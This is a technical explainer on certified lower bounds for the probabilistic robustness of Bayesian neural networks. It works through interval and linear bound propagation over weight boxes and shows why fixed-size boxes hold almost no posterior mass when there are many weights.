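# Lower bounds on probabilistic robustness from fixed-size weight boxes, and why they shrink in high dimensions

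## Bayesian neural networks and the probability of being robust

A neural network uses layers of arithmetic to turn an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights and biases (both called "weights" from here on). Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over its weights, so it represents many ordinary networks, some more probable than others. Drawing a value for every weight from the distribution gives one of these networks.

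Much of the interest in BNNs comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network changes its answer. Ordinary networks are easily fooled this way. Some researchers have hoped that BNNs are harder to fool because they represent their own uncertainty. One can measure a BNN's robustness on a particular image by the probability that a network drawn from it gives the same answer for every small alteration of that image.

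### From training data to a distribution over weights

Training a BNN starts from a prior, a distribution over the weights that expresses what one assumes before seeing any data. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

Here w is the list of all the weights, D is the training data, and p(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w gives to that data. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after training. The posterior shifts probability towards settings that fit the data well. The denominator, p(D), is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which is intractable for a neural network (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*).

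Variational inference gets around this by settling for an approximation. One picks a family of simple distributions and searches it for the member q that lies closest to the true posterior. The best-known version for neural networks is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, introduced. In its usual form each weight gets its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, independent of all the other weights. "Closest" means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Nobody can compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising a cost that one can estimate:

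KL(q ‖ prior) − average over q of log p(D | w)

The first term penalises q for differing from the prior, and the second rewards it for fitting the data on average. Each training step draws standard Gaussian noise z for every weight, sets w = μ + σz, computes the usual gradients for that network, and uses them to adjust μ and σ. Each weight therefore has two parameters to learn, twice as many as in an ordinary network. The sampling also makes training unstable. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) reports in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that Bayes by Backprop does not converge on large models, and points out that a BNN need not have random weights in every layer.

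From here on, "the posterior" means the fitted Gaussian q, as it does in the certification papers. A guarantee about q does not measure how well q matches the true posterior.

The number of random weights, n, will matter a great deal later, so it is worth counting once. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grey image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Take a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and ten outputs, one per digit. Every hidden unit has a weight for each pixel and a bias, and every output has a weight for each hidden unit and a bias:

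784 · 128 + 128 + 128 · 10 + 10 = 101,770

This network is small by modern standards, but its posterior is a distribution over 101,770 dimensions. If only the output layer were random, n would fall to 1,290.

### Robustness around one image

It is generally hopeless to define mathematically what makes a picture a seven. Bollig (2026) makes the same point about cats and dogs in *Verification of Neural Networks*, and adds that if we could write down such a definition, we would probably not need the network. But we can state precisely that small changes to an image should not change its label, by specifying a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs.

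The input region, T, contains every image within ε of a given one. Usually this means that each pixel's brightness may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others, which makes T a box in the space of images. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.025 lets each pixel change by up to 2.5% of the full range.

The safe output set, S, consists of all outputs that satisfy the linear constraints C·y + d ≥ 0, where y is the vector of output scores and C and d are a fixed matrix and vector. For an image of a seven, the constraints can be nine inequalities, y₇ − yⱼ ≥ 0, one for each other digit j, which together require the score for seven to be at least as high as the rest. In its MNIST experiments, *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) takes the label to protect from the BNN's own prediction on the unaltered image. "Safe"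 therefore means that the prediction stays the same, so a BNN that consistently reads a seven as a one would still count as safe.

With T and S in hand, the quantity of interest is

P_safe(T, S) = the probability, over w drawn from the posterior, that f_w(x) is in S for every x in T

where f_w is the network with weights w. Some papers call this probabilistic safety and others probabilistic robustness. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, had earlier posed the problem from the opposite side, as the probability that some point in the region changes the prediction.

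P_safe is a demanding measure because the condition "for every x in T" is inside the probability. Suppose a posterior consists of ten equally likely networks, each of which misclassifies exactly one image in T, a different image for each network. At least nine of the ten are right at any single image, but none is right on all of T, so P_safe is zero. Wicker and colleagues prove that, in general, P_safe cannot exceed the probability of a safe output at the worst single point of T.

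### The safe set of weights

All the randomness in P_safe comes from the weights. Once w is fixed, the network either is safe on all of T or is not. So one can sort the weight vectors in advance and collect the good ones into the safe set of weights:

H = all w such that f_w(x) is in S for every x in T

A network drawn from the posterior is safe exactly when its weights are in H, so P_safe equals the posterior mass of H, which is the integral of q over H. This turns a question about how networks behave into one about how much probability a region of weight space contains.

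*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) gives an example small enough to draw. The network has two weights and computes ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Both weights follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the only input is x = 1, and an output is safe if it is at most 1. The output is w₁w₂ when both weights are positive and 0 otherwise, so H is the whole plane except the area above the curve w₁w₂ = 1 in the upper right quarter. Integrating the two Gaussians over H gives P_safe ≈ 0.948.

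No similar method works for the MNIST network. Even deciding whether one weight vector belongs to H requires checking the network with those weights on infinitely many images. If the hidden units are ReLUs, each is either on or off, and fixing the state of every unit leaves a linear problem that standard software solves quickly. But 128 units allow up to 2¹²⁸ combinations of states, about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

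Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that probably no algorithm can verify every ReLU network quickly. They took 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses, and turned any instance of it into a ReLU network. For a clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃, each 0 or 1, the network computes 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up the clauses gives a network that reaches a certain output only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a fixed network has an input with a specified kind of output, such as an unsafe one, is therefore NP-complete. Proving safety is the complementary problem of showing that no unsafe input exists, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that this is co-NP-complete. (The BNN papers tend to say "NP-complete" for both.)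 *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

These are worst-case results and shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Katz and colleagues' solver, for example, proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. An exact answer for a BNN is out of reach mainly because H contains infinitely many weight vectors, so checking them one at a time never finishes. Checking many at once is harder than checking one because the weights become unknowns too, and the network multiplies them by other unknowns. Batten and colleagues note that the exact solvers for ordinary networks cannot handle the resulting polynomial terms directly. Even with a full description of H, computing the probability would still require an integral over an irregular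 region in 101,770 dimensions.

### Two quantities that P_safe is not

In practice, a BNN usually averages the class probabilities of many sampled networks and predicts the class with the highest average. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) defines decision robustness for this averaged prediction. It holds if the BNN's final decision is in S for every x in T. Decision robustness is therefore a yes-or-no property of the whole BNN, while P_safe is a proportion of its individual networks.

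A BNN's averaged decision can be robust when P_safe is low, and it can be wrong when P_safe is high. Suppose the ten networks from the earlier example, which each misclassify a different image, give the correct class a probability of 0.99 where they are right and 0.01 where they are wrong. The average for the correct class never drops below about 0.89, so the decision is robust although P_safe is zero. Now suppose there are two classes and 90% of the networks are safe on all of T, but at one image they give the correct class a probability of only 0.51. If the other 10% give it 0.01 there, the average is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.46, and the BNN misclassifies that image although P_safe is 0.9. A high P_safe does protect the averaged decision if the safe networks are also confident.

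The other quantity is the probability that random noise in the input changes the output of a fixed network. It requires an assumed distribution over inputs, which P_safe does not need. Wicker and colleagues stress that the weights are the only source of randomness in P_safe, and T is the set of inputs over which the worst case is taken. The difference is large in practice, because adversarial examples often occupy a negligible part of the input space, as Cardelli and colleagues point out. A network with a tiny region of adversarial images inside T would almost never fail under random noise, but it would still count as unsafe in P_safe.

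### What a lower bound is worth

Computing P_safe exactly is infeasible, so the methods in the certification papers compute a number p that is provably no greater than P_safe. Such a number is called a certified lower bound, and a method is sound if it never returns a number larger than P_safe. Sampling networks and testing them also gives an estimate of P_safe, but unlike a certified bound, a guarantee obtained that way has some chance of being wrong.

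Finding part of H is enough to give a sound lower bound on P_safe. If every weight vector in a region is safe, the region's posterior mass is at most P_safe. In the two-weight example, a negative w₁ always gives a safe output. Half of all draws have a negative w₁, so 0.5 is a certified lower bound. A negative w₂ also always gives a safe output, and counting the draws where either weight is negative raises the bound to 0.75. This bound is tighter, meaning closer to the true value of 0.948.

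Zero is also a sound lower bound for every BNN, image and ε, because no probability is negative. It takes no computation and rules out no value of P_safe, so soundness alone is a poor standard for judging a method. If a BNN must have a P_safe of at least 0.95 to be deployed, a lower bound of 0.96 shows that it meets the requirement. A bound of 0.02 does not show whether it does. The BNN may be fragile, or the method may have found only a small part of H, and we can't tell which from the bound alone.

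In 2020, Wicker and colleagues proposed searching for parts of H by drawing boxes of one fixed size around weight vectors sampled from the posterior. The resulting bound is correct, but with many weights it is often close to zero, and so nearly useless, even when almost every network sampled from the posterior is robust. This happens mainly because a box of fixed size can hold very little probability when n is large.

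## How sampled weight boxes produce a certified bound

Wicker and colleagues test whole boxes of weight vectors. A weight box gives every weight its own range of values, and one proof about the box covers the infinitely many networks inside it. Testing vectors one at a time can never certify any of H, because each single vector has probability zero under a Gaussian posterior.

Their algorithm takes a BNN with a Gaussian posterior, an input region T, a safe output set S, a number of draws N, and a half-width λ that is the same for every box. It then works as follows:

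1. Draw a weight vector w* from the posterior.
2. Build the box w* ± λσ, in which each weight may lie up to λ of its own standard deviations above or below the drawn value.
3. Compute limits on the output scores that hold for every network in the box and every input in T.
4. Keep the box if these limits prove that every output is in S. Otherwise discard it.
5. After N draws, add up the posterior mass of the kept boxes, without counting any overlap twice.

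The total is the certified lower bound. Drawing the centres from the posterior is just a convenient way to place boxes where they will contain more probability. Wicker and colleagues drew between 2,000 and 10,500 boxes per property for a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and used between three and ten boxes in their 2023 experiments.

Published descriptions of the method differ on the width of the box. In the text of the 2020 paper, the half-width is λ times the variance of each weight. Batten and colleagues reprint an excerpt of the accompanying code that multiplies λ by the standard deviation instead, and they describe the method the same way. The 2023 algorithm still uses the variance, although the experiments in the same paper report half-widths in standard deviations.

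The authors must have intended the standard deviation. If σ = 0.001, the variance is 0.000001, so λ = 3 would give a half-width of only 0.003 standard deviations. Even when centred on the mean, such a range contains only 0.24% of the weight's probability, compared with 99.7% for a half-width of three standard deviations. Both versions give a valid bound, because step 5 uses the actual edges of each box, but using the variance would make the bound far smaller.

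### Checking every network in a box at once

Step 3, checking whether a box is safe, is the difficult one. For an image of a seven, a box is safe if y₇ − yⱼ ≥ 0 for every other digit j, every network in the box and every image in T. Finding the exact minimum of y₇ − yⱼ is at least as hard as verifying a single network, since a box of zero width contains just one. Wicker and colleagues instead compute a lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is at least zero for every j, the box is safe. If it is negative for some j, the box may still be safe, but the algorithm cannot prove it and discards the box.

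The simpler way to get such a number is interval bound propagation (IBP), which already existed for ordinary networks. It starts with a range for each pixel and computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the outputs. Each unit adds up products w·h, where w is a weight and h is a value from the previous layer (or a pixel, in the first layer). In a BNN the weights have ranges too, so both factors can vary.

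The product takes its extremes at the ends of the two ranges. If h stays fixed, w·h follows a straight line as w varies, so its smallest and largest values occur at the lowest or highest w. The same is true for h when w stays fixed. That leaves four corners to compare:

smallest w·h = min(w_lo·h_lo, w_lo·h_hi, w_hi·h_lo, w_hi·h_hi)

The largest value is the maximum of the same four products. If w is between −1 and 2 and h is between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so wh is between −4 and 8. Adding the smallest products and the smallest bias gives a lower limit on the unit's input, and adding the largest products and the largest bias gives an upper limit. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both limits gives the range of the unit's output.

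Narrow ranges for the weights can add up to a wide range for a unit's input. Batten and colleagues trained some of their MNIST networks to have posterior standard deviations of about 0.001. With λ = 3, each weight can move by 0.003 in either direction. If the brightnesses of an image's pixels add up to 100, which is typical for MNIST, the input to a hidden unit can move by about 0.3 in either direction even if no pixel changes.

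IBP also loses information because it treats all the ranges as independent. Suppose two hidden units take the same pixel x, which is between 0 and 1, as input. The first multiplies it by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1, the second by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output can't be negative, since the first weight is always larger. But IBP gives the units the ranges 0 to 2.1 and 0 to 1.1, so its lower bound on the output is 0 − 1.1 = −1.1, which would require x to be 0 for the first unit and 1 for the second. If safety required the output to be at least zero, the algorithm would discard this box even though it is safe.

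Wicker and colleagues avoid this problem in the last layer. They subtract the two sets of output weights first and multiply the difference by the hidden values, instead of bounding y₇ and yⱼ separately and then subtracting. This doesn't help in the pixel example, because the units there share something one layer earlier.

### Replacing ranges with linear bounds

Linear bound propagation (LBP) solves the pixel example. It bounds each unit below and above by linear functions of the pixels and weights, instead of by two numbers. If two units depend on the same pixel x, their bounds both contain x, and the x terms can partly cancel.

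LBP has to replace every nonlinear part of the network, such as the activation functions, with linear bounds. For example, if the input to a ReLU is between −1 and 3, its output is never below 0 and never above the line 0.75·(input + 1), which joins the two ends of the graph. In a BNN, LBP also has to bound the product w·h, because w varies as well as h. In an ordinary network w is fixed, so the product is already linear in h.

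Wicker and colleagues bound the product with inequalities that G. P. McCormick published in 1976 in work on optimisation. Neither w − w_lo nor h − h_lo can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

w·h ≥ w_lo·h + w·h_lo − w_lo·h_lo

In the same way, (w_hi − w)(h − h_lo) ≥ 0 gives

w·h ≤ w_hi·h + w·h_lo − w_hi·h_lo

On the right-hand sides, w and h are never multiplied together, so both bounds are linear. In the pixel example, the lowest value of x is 0, so the inequalities reduce to a lower bound of 1.9x on the first unit and an upper bound of 1.1x on the second. Their difference is at least 0.8x, which is never negative, so LBP proves the box safe.

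In a deeper network, LBP substitutes these bounds into one another layer by layer until it has a linear function of the pixels and weights that is never greater than y₇ − yⱼ. A linear function is easy to minimize over a box because each variable just needs to be set to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller.

LBP usually gives tighter limits than IBP but takes longer. For a network with K hidden layers whose largest weight matrix is a × b, checking one box takes O(K·a·b) time with IBP and O(K²·a·b) with LBP. On one property of the collision-avoidance network, 10,500 boxes took Wicker and colleagues 136 seconds with IBP and 723 seconds with LBP. That network has one hidden layer, so K and K² are equal, and the roughly fivefold difference must come from the extra work LBP does within each layer.

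### From safe boxes to a lower bound

Boxes suit both halves of the method. Bound propagation needs a separate range for each weight, and a box consists of exactly that. A box's mass is also easy to compute when the weights are independent, because the probability that all of them fall in their ranges is the product of the separate probabilities. If weight i ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, then

mass = ∏ᵢ ½ · [erf((μᵢ − lᵢ) / (σᵢ√2)) − erf((μᵢ − uᵢ) / (σᵢ√2))]

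Here the product runs over all n weights, and erf is the error function, which is used to compute areas under a Gaussian curve. A range centred on the weight's mean contributes a factor of erf(λ/√2), which is 0.683 for λ = 1, 0.954 for λ = 2 and 0.997 for λ = 3. Sampled boxes are generally off-centre and contain less probability. If the drawn value is one standard deviation above the mean and λ = 1, the range runs from μ to μ + 2σ and its factor is 0.477.

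This formula holds only if the weights are independent. If they are correlated, the mass no longer splits into one factor per weight, and Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating it by Monte Carlo sampling. That would bring back some of the sampling error that a certified bound is supposed to exclude.

Adding up the masses is only correct if the boxes are disjoint. The 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes into disjoint ones. The merging needs care because the union of two overlapping boxes is rarely a box, and a larger box drawn around both would include weights that the algorithm never verified. In 2023 Wicker and colleagues corrected the sum instead. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the same formula gives its mass. By the Bonferroni inequalities, subtracting the mass of every pairwise overlap from the sum of the box masses gives a lower bound on the mass of the union. (The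 formula as printed has its signs reversed.) The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes, from 10 pairs for five boxes to about 55 million for 10,500.

The main theorem of the 2020 paper is that the result, p, never exceeds P_safe. Bound propagation covers every output that networks in a box can produce, so every kept box lies entirely inside H. The boxes are disjoint after merging, so p is the mass of part of H and cannot exceed P_safe.

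The theorem holds for any set of draws. An unlucky set yields fewer safe boxes and a smaller lower bound, but the bound is still valid.

However, the theorem does not guarantee that p gets close to P_safe. Wicker and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that p may fall short even with unlimited draws, because bound propagation can fail to verify some safe boxes.

### The algorithm on a network with two weights

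The two-weight network of Batten and colleagues is small enough that the algorithm can be run by hand. Its weights are standard Gaussian, and its output is ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁)). The output is safe if it is at most 1, which gives a P_safe of about 0.948.

IBP is exact for this network because each weight appears only once. If a box's upper limits on w₁ and w₂ are u₁ and u₂, the largest output is u₁u₂ when both limits are positive and 0 otherwise. The upper right corner of a box therefore determines whether the whole box is safe.

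The first example is a square centred on the mean, with both weights between −λ and λ. Its largest output is λ², so the largest safe square of this kind has λ = 1. Each weight falls in this range with probability 0.683, so the square's mass is 0.683² ≈ 0.466, less than half of P_safe. Bound propagation is exact here, so the loss comes entirely from trying to fill H with one square. H extends without limit to the left and downwards, but the unsafe area in one corner of the plane forces the square to stop at 1 in every direction.

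The algorithm can do better by using several squares. Suppose λ = 1 and the first three draws are as follows:

| Drawn (w₁, w₂) | Range of w₁ | Range of w₂ | Largest output | Decision | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.8) | −1.5 to 0.5 | −0.2 to 1.8 | 0.9 | keep | 0.339 |
| (0.3, −1.0) | −0.7 to 1.3 | −2.0 to 0.0 | 0 | keep | 0.316 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | −0.4 to 1.6 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 2.24 | discard | none counted |

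The two kept squares overlap where w₁ is between −0.7 and 0.5 and w₂ is between −0.2 and 0. The overlap has a mass of 0.036, so the bound is 0.339 + 0.316 − 0.036 = 0.619. The third draw adds nothing to the bound. The drawn network is safe, with an output of 0.24, and would count as a success in a sampled estimate, but the algorithm has to discard its box because some other networks in the box are unsafe.

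More draws would raise the bound toward 0.948. Every safe point in this example, except those exactly on the boundary curve, lies inside some safe square with λ = 1, so with enough draws the kept squares cover practically all of H. In two dimensions, the only drawback of a fixed box size is the extra computing time. With 101,770 weights, extra draws help little because each box holds almost no probability.

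### Posteriors made of finitely many networks

Some training methods produce a list of weight vectors instead of a Gaussian. The best known is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which generates a chain of weight vectors whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the chain grows. In practice, users stop the chain after a finite number of vectors and treat the resulting list as the posterior.

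When the posterior is a finite list of networks, Wicker and colleagues set λ to zero, which shrinks each box to a single weight vector with its own probability. If the list contains 500 equally likely networks, each has probability 1/500. The algorithm checks them one by one, with only the input varying, and adds 1/500 for each network that it proves safe. If it proves 480 of them safe, the certified lower bound is 0.96, regardless of how many weights each network has.

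For a Gaussian posterior, the same calculation gives only an estimate. If 480 of 500 sampled networks pass the check, the result is 0.96, but the other networks that the Gaussian could produce remain unchecked, whereas a finite list can be checked in full. The near-zero bounds therefore arise from continuous posteriors, where a single weight vector has zero probability and the algorithm must add up the probability of boxes with some width. Bound propagation can still fail to certify a safe network from a finite list, which lowers the bound, but this loss doesn't depend on the probability mass of a box.

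Finite posteriors are also quicker to certify, because distinct weight vectors cannot overlap and the sum needs no correction. In the 2023 collision-avoidance experiments, computing bounds took an average of 0.073 seconds for the HMC posterior and 0.544 seconds for the Gaussian one. However, the guarantee covers only the networks on the list, not the continuous posterior that HMC approximates or a new list from another run.

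### Upper bounds from unsafe boxes

In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added an upper bound, which can help to tell whether a low lower bound comes from a fragile BNN or from sampled boxes that miss most of H. They compute it from boxes in which every network is unsafe. If these boxes have a total mass of 0.3, P_safe is at most 0.7.

To prove that a whole box is unsafe, the algorithm needs only one input in T for which every network in the box gives an output outside S. It draws a weight vector and runs a gradient-based adversarial attack on that network, searching T for an input that changes the prediction. It then fixes this input and propagates only the weight box. If all the possible outputs lie outside S, the box counts as unsafe. The upper bound remains valid even if the attack is poor, though it may be looser.

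In the two-weight example, a draw of (2.1, 2.1) with λ = 1 gives a square from 1.1 to 3.1 in both directions. The smallest output of any network in it is 1.1² = 1.21, so every network in it is unsafe. The square has a mass of 0.018, which lowers the upper bound to 0.982. Together with the three earlier draws, this places P_safe between 0.619 and 0.982. Boxes that contain both safe and unsafe networks contribute to neither bound. Unsafe boxes are the same size as safe ones, so with many weights the upper bound tends to stay close to 1 for the same reason that the lower bound stays close to 0.

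Wicker and colleagues also use weight boxes to bound the BNN's averaged prediction. For each box, safe or unsafe, the algorithm finds the lowest probability that any network inside assigns to the correct class on any input in T, and multiplies it by the box's posterior mass. The sum over disjoint boxes is a lower bound on the averaged probability of the correct class, with everything outside the boxes counted as zero. This bound can't exceed the total mass of the boxes, so if they cover 2% of the posterior, it is at most 0.02, however confident and robust the networks are.

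## Why a fixed-size box holds almost no probability when there are many weights

A weight box contains a network only if every weight in the network lies inside its own range. Even if each range covers more than 99% of its weight's probability, a network with 100,000 weights can still be very likely to have at least one weight outside its range.

### The most that one box can hold

When the weights are independent, the mass of a box is a product with one factor per weight. Each factor is largest when the range is centred on the weight's mean. Sliding a centred range to the right adds a strip at the right end and removes an equally wide strip at the left end. The removed strip is closer to the mean, where the Gaussian curve is higher, so the range loses more probability than it gains. With λ = 3, a centred range holds 0.9973 of the probability, while a range whose centre is one standard deviation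 off holds 0.9772.

The best box of a given size is therefore centred on the mean of every weight, and its mass is

largest possible mass = erf(λ/√2)ⁿ

No box with half-width λ can hold more probability than this, wherever the algorithm puts it and however robust the BNN is. The formula does not include the means or standard deviations because λ measures each range in units of that weight's σ. Two posteriors with the same number of weights therefore have the same limit, even if one is a hundred times narrower than the other.

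Batten and colleagues calculate that with λ = 3 and 1,000 parameters, a single box gives a lower bound of less than 0.08 on P_safe. They round the per-weight factor up to 0.9974; the unrounded factor gives 0.067. So even if every network in the posterior is safe and bound propagation is perfect, one box of this size can't give a bound above 7%.

Their example describes a BNN "with k nodes" and raises the factor to the power k. The exponent should be the number of weights, since each weight has its own range, and their figure for 1,000 parameters does use the number of weights. For the MNIST network with 128 hidden units, raising 0.9973 to the number of hidden and output nodes (138) gives about 0.69, while raising it to the number of weights (101,770) gives about 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰.

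A thousand weights is also very few, since an MNIST network with a single hidden unit already has 805. With λ = 3, the largest possible mass halves for every 256 weights added.

The formula assumes that the weights are independent, which is the worst case for a centred box. If the weights are correlated but have the same individual standard deviations, the box holds at least as much probability as the product, and possibly far more. In the extreme case where all the weights rise and fall together, the box holds a probability of 0.9973 however many weights there are. The usual variational posterior has no correlations, however, so the box holds only the product.

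### Boxes around sampled weights

Fixed-size sampling does even worse than this limit because it centres its boxes on draws from the posterior instead of on the mean. About 32% of a Gaussian's draws are more than one standard deviation from its mean, so in the MNIST network a sampled centre is off by more than one standard deviation in about 32,000 weights, and by more than two in about 4,600.

The mass of the box around a sampled centre w* is the probability that a second, independent draw w lands within λσ of w* in every weight. The average mass over sampled centres is therefore the probability that two independent draws differ by at most λσ in every weight.

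For a single weight, each of the two draws has variance σ². The variances of independent quantities add, so the difference between the draws is a Gaussian with mean 0, variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2·σ. A distance of λσ is then only λ/√2 standard deviations of the difference, and the two draws are that close with probability erf(λ/2). Multiplying over all the weights gives

average mass around a sampled centre = erf(λ/2)ⁿ

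With λ = 3, the factor per weight is 0.966 for a sampled box and 0.997 for the centred box. The chance that a weight falls outside the box is therefore 3.4% instead of 0.27%, more than twelve times as high, and multiplying the factors across all the weights magnifies the difference. For 1,000 weights, the average mass of a sampled box is about 10⁻¹⁵, compared with 0.067 for the centred box. A few sampled centres fall near the mean and pull this average up, so a typical sampled box holds closer to 10⁻¹⁶.

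A sampled box with half-width λ holds, on average, the same mass as a centred box with half-width λ/√2, so a sampled box must be about 1.41 times as wide to hold as much.

### Where the draws are

With thousands of weights, almost no posterior draw is near the mean, where the posterior is densest. Wicker and colleagues expect boxes built around posterior draws to be near this densest region, which fits the two-weight example but does not hold in high dimensions.

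If zᵢ is the deviation of weight i from its mean, measured in that weight's standard deviations, then the squared distance of a draw from the mean is z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ². Each term averages 1 and has variance 2, so the sum averages n and has variance 2n. For large n the spread is small compared with the average, so the distance is close to √n, give or take about 0.7. In the MNIST network √n is 319, and more than 99% of draws lie between 317 and 321 standard deviations from the mean.

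Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019), in *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, call this thin shell a "soap-bubble". The density is highest at the mean and falls off exponentially with distance, but the amount of space at a given distance grows roughly like the distance to the power n. Nearly all the probability therefore lies in a narrow band, because there is too little space closer to the mean and too little density farther out. With 1,000 weights, the density at a typical draw is lower than at the mean by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁷.

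Farquhar and colleagues studied the shell because it makes BNNs hard to train. Draws that are far apart give very different gradients, which makes the training signal noisy. These distances also matter for certification. Two independent draws are typically √(2n) standard deviations apart, or 451 in the MNIST network. A typical draw is therefore 1.41 times as far from a sampled centre as from the mean, and sampled boxes need to be wider by the same factor.

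A box can reach the shell with a half-width much smaller than 319. A centred box with λ = 3 extends only three standard deviations along each weight, but its corners are 3√n, or 957, standard deviations from the mean, well beyond the shell. A draw is inside this box if its largest deviation in any single weight is at most three standard deviations, regardless of its overall distance from the mean.

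The masses are tiny because the box contains a draw only if every weight is within three standard deviations of its mean. Each weight falls outside that range with probability 0.0027, so a typical draw of the MNIST network has about 275 such weights. When many independent events are each unlikely, and m of them happen on average, the chance that none happens is about e⁻ᵐ. Here that is e⁻²⁷⁵, which agrees with the exact mass to within a factor of two. When the box is centred on a sampled set of weights instead of the means, an average of about 3,450 weights fall outside it, so the average mass is smaller still.

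### How abruptly the mass changes with the width

The count m is also the easiest way to see what happens as the boxes get wider. Applied to the 101,770 weights of the MNIST network, the two formulas give the following values:

| λ | Mass of a centred box | Average mass around a sampled centre |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵²⁴ |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 6 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ |
| 4.5 | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁵ |
| 5 | 0.94 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
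| 6 | 0.9998 | 0.11 |
| 7 | above 0.9999 | 0.93 |

A centred box goes from holding practically nothing to holding almost everything between λ = 4 and λ = 5. Its mass passes 1% at about λ = 4.08 and 99% at about λ = 5.33. Cutting the half-width by a tenth, from 4.5 to 4.05, reduces the mass from 0.50 to 0.005. The smallest mass in the table, 10⁻¹⁵²⁴, would be rounded to zero in double-precision arithmetic, which can't represent positive numbers below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴.

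The mass rises this suddenly because it is roughly e⁻ᵐ, and m falls very quickly as λ grows. Between λ = 4 and λ = 5, the probability that a given weight is out of range drops by a factor of about 110, so m falls from 6.4 to 0.06 and the mass rises from 0.0016 to 0.94.

One can estimate where the jump happens without a computer. For large λ, the probability that a weight deviates by more than λ standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−λ²/2), apart from a factor that varies much more slowly. The average count m is then about n·e^(−λ²/2), which reaches 1 when λ²/2 = ln n. This gives the threshold for a centred box, and widening it by √2 gives the threshold for a sampled one:

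centred box: λ ≈ √(2 ln n)

sampled centre: λ ≈ 2√(ln n)

For the MNIST network, these half-widths are 4.80 and 6.79. Both are slightly high, because the estimate neglects a factor that makes large deviations rarer. The masses are already about 0.85 at these half-widths, and they pass one half at 4.50 and 6.36.

The thresholds grow slowly because they depend on the logarithm of n. A centred box holds half the posterior at λ = 3.39 for 1,000 weights, at 4.50 for 101,770 and at 6.17 for a billion. A half-width that works for a small network can hold almost none of the posterior for a larger one, but a modest increase restores the mass. Weight boxes can therefore still be useful in high dimensions, provided that bound propagation can verify the wider box.

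Reducing the number of random weights also increases the probability inside the box. If only the output layer of the MNIST network is random, n is 1,290, and a centred box with λ = 4 holds 0.92 of the posterior instead of 0.0016.

### How many boxes would be enough

If one box holds too little, the obvious remedy is to use more of them. Batten and colleagues object that the number needed is exponential. The total mass of N boxes can't exceed N times the mass of the best one, so

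certified lower bound ≤ N · erf(λ/√2)ⁿ

This limit overestimates what the boxes can certify, because it assumes both that every box is centred on the mean and that no two boxes overlap, which is impossible. Even so, 10,500 boxes with λ = 3 could certify at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹⁶ for the MNIST network. A bound of 0.5 would take more than 10¹¹⁹ boxes.

For sampled centres, the bound is on average at most N·erf(λ/2)ⁿ. With λ = 3 and only 1,000 weights, this limit would reach 0.5 after about 5 × 10¹⁴ draws. Wicker and colleagues checked about 77 boxes per second with IBP on one property of their 2020 collision-avoidance network. At that speed, checking that many boxes would take roughly 190,000 years.

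If the box size stays fixed, the number of boxes needed grows exponentially with the size of the hidden layer, as Batten and colleagues say. Wicker and colleagues state in their 2023 paper that, for a given approximation error, the number of samples has to grow quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. By that rule, doubling the hidden layer of the MNIST network from 128 to 256 units would require four times as many boxes. But it also doubles the number of weights, to 203,530, and with λ = 3 the minimum number of boxes for a bound of 0.5 rises from about 10¹¹⁹ to about 5 × 10²³⁸. Fewer boxes could suffice only if λ increased along with the network.

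The limit also conflicts with some of the results in the same 2023 paper. For its collision-avoidance experiment, Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes with a half-width of 2.5 standard deviations. The networks have four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, which makes 1,255 weights. Five such boxes can hold at most

5 · erf(2.5/√2)¹²⁵⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷

of an independent Gaussian posterior. Yet the paper reports certified lower bounds above 0.98 for 74% of about 1.8 million input regions.

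The mismatch is even larger for MNIST. The paper again uses five boxes with a half-width of 2.5, on the network with 128 hidden units. Their total mass is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁵², and the lower bound on the BNN's averaged probability for the correct class can't exceed that total. Yet the reported bound averages above 0.5 for pixel changes of up to 0.075.

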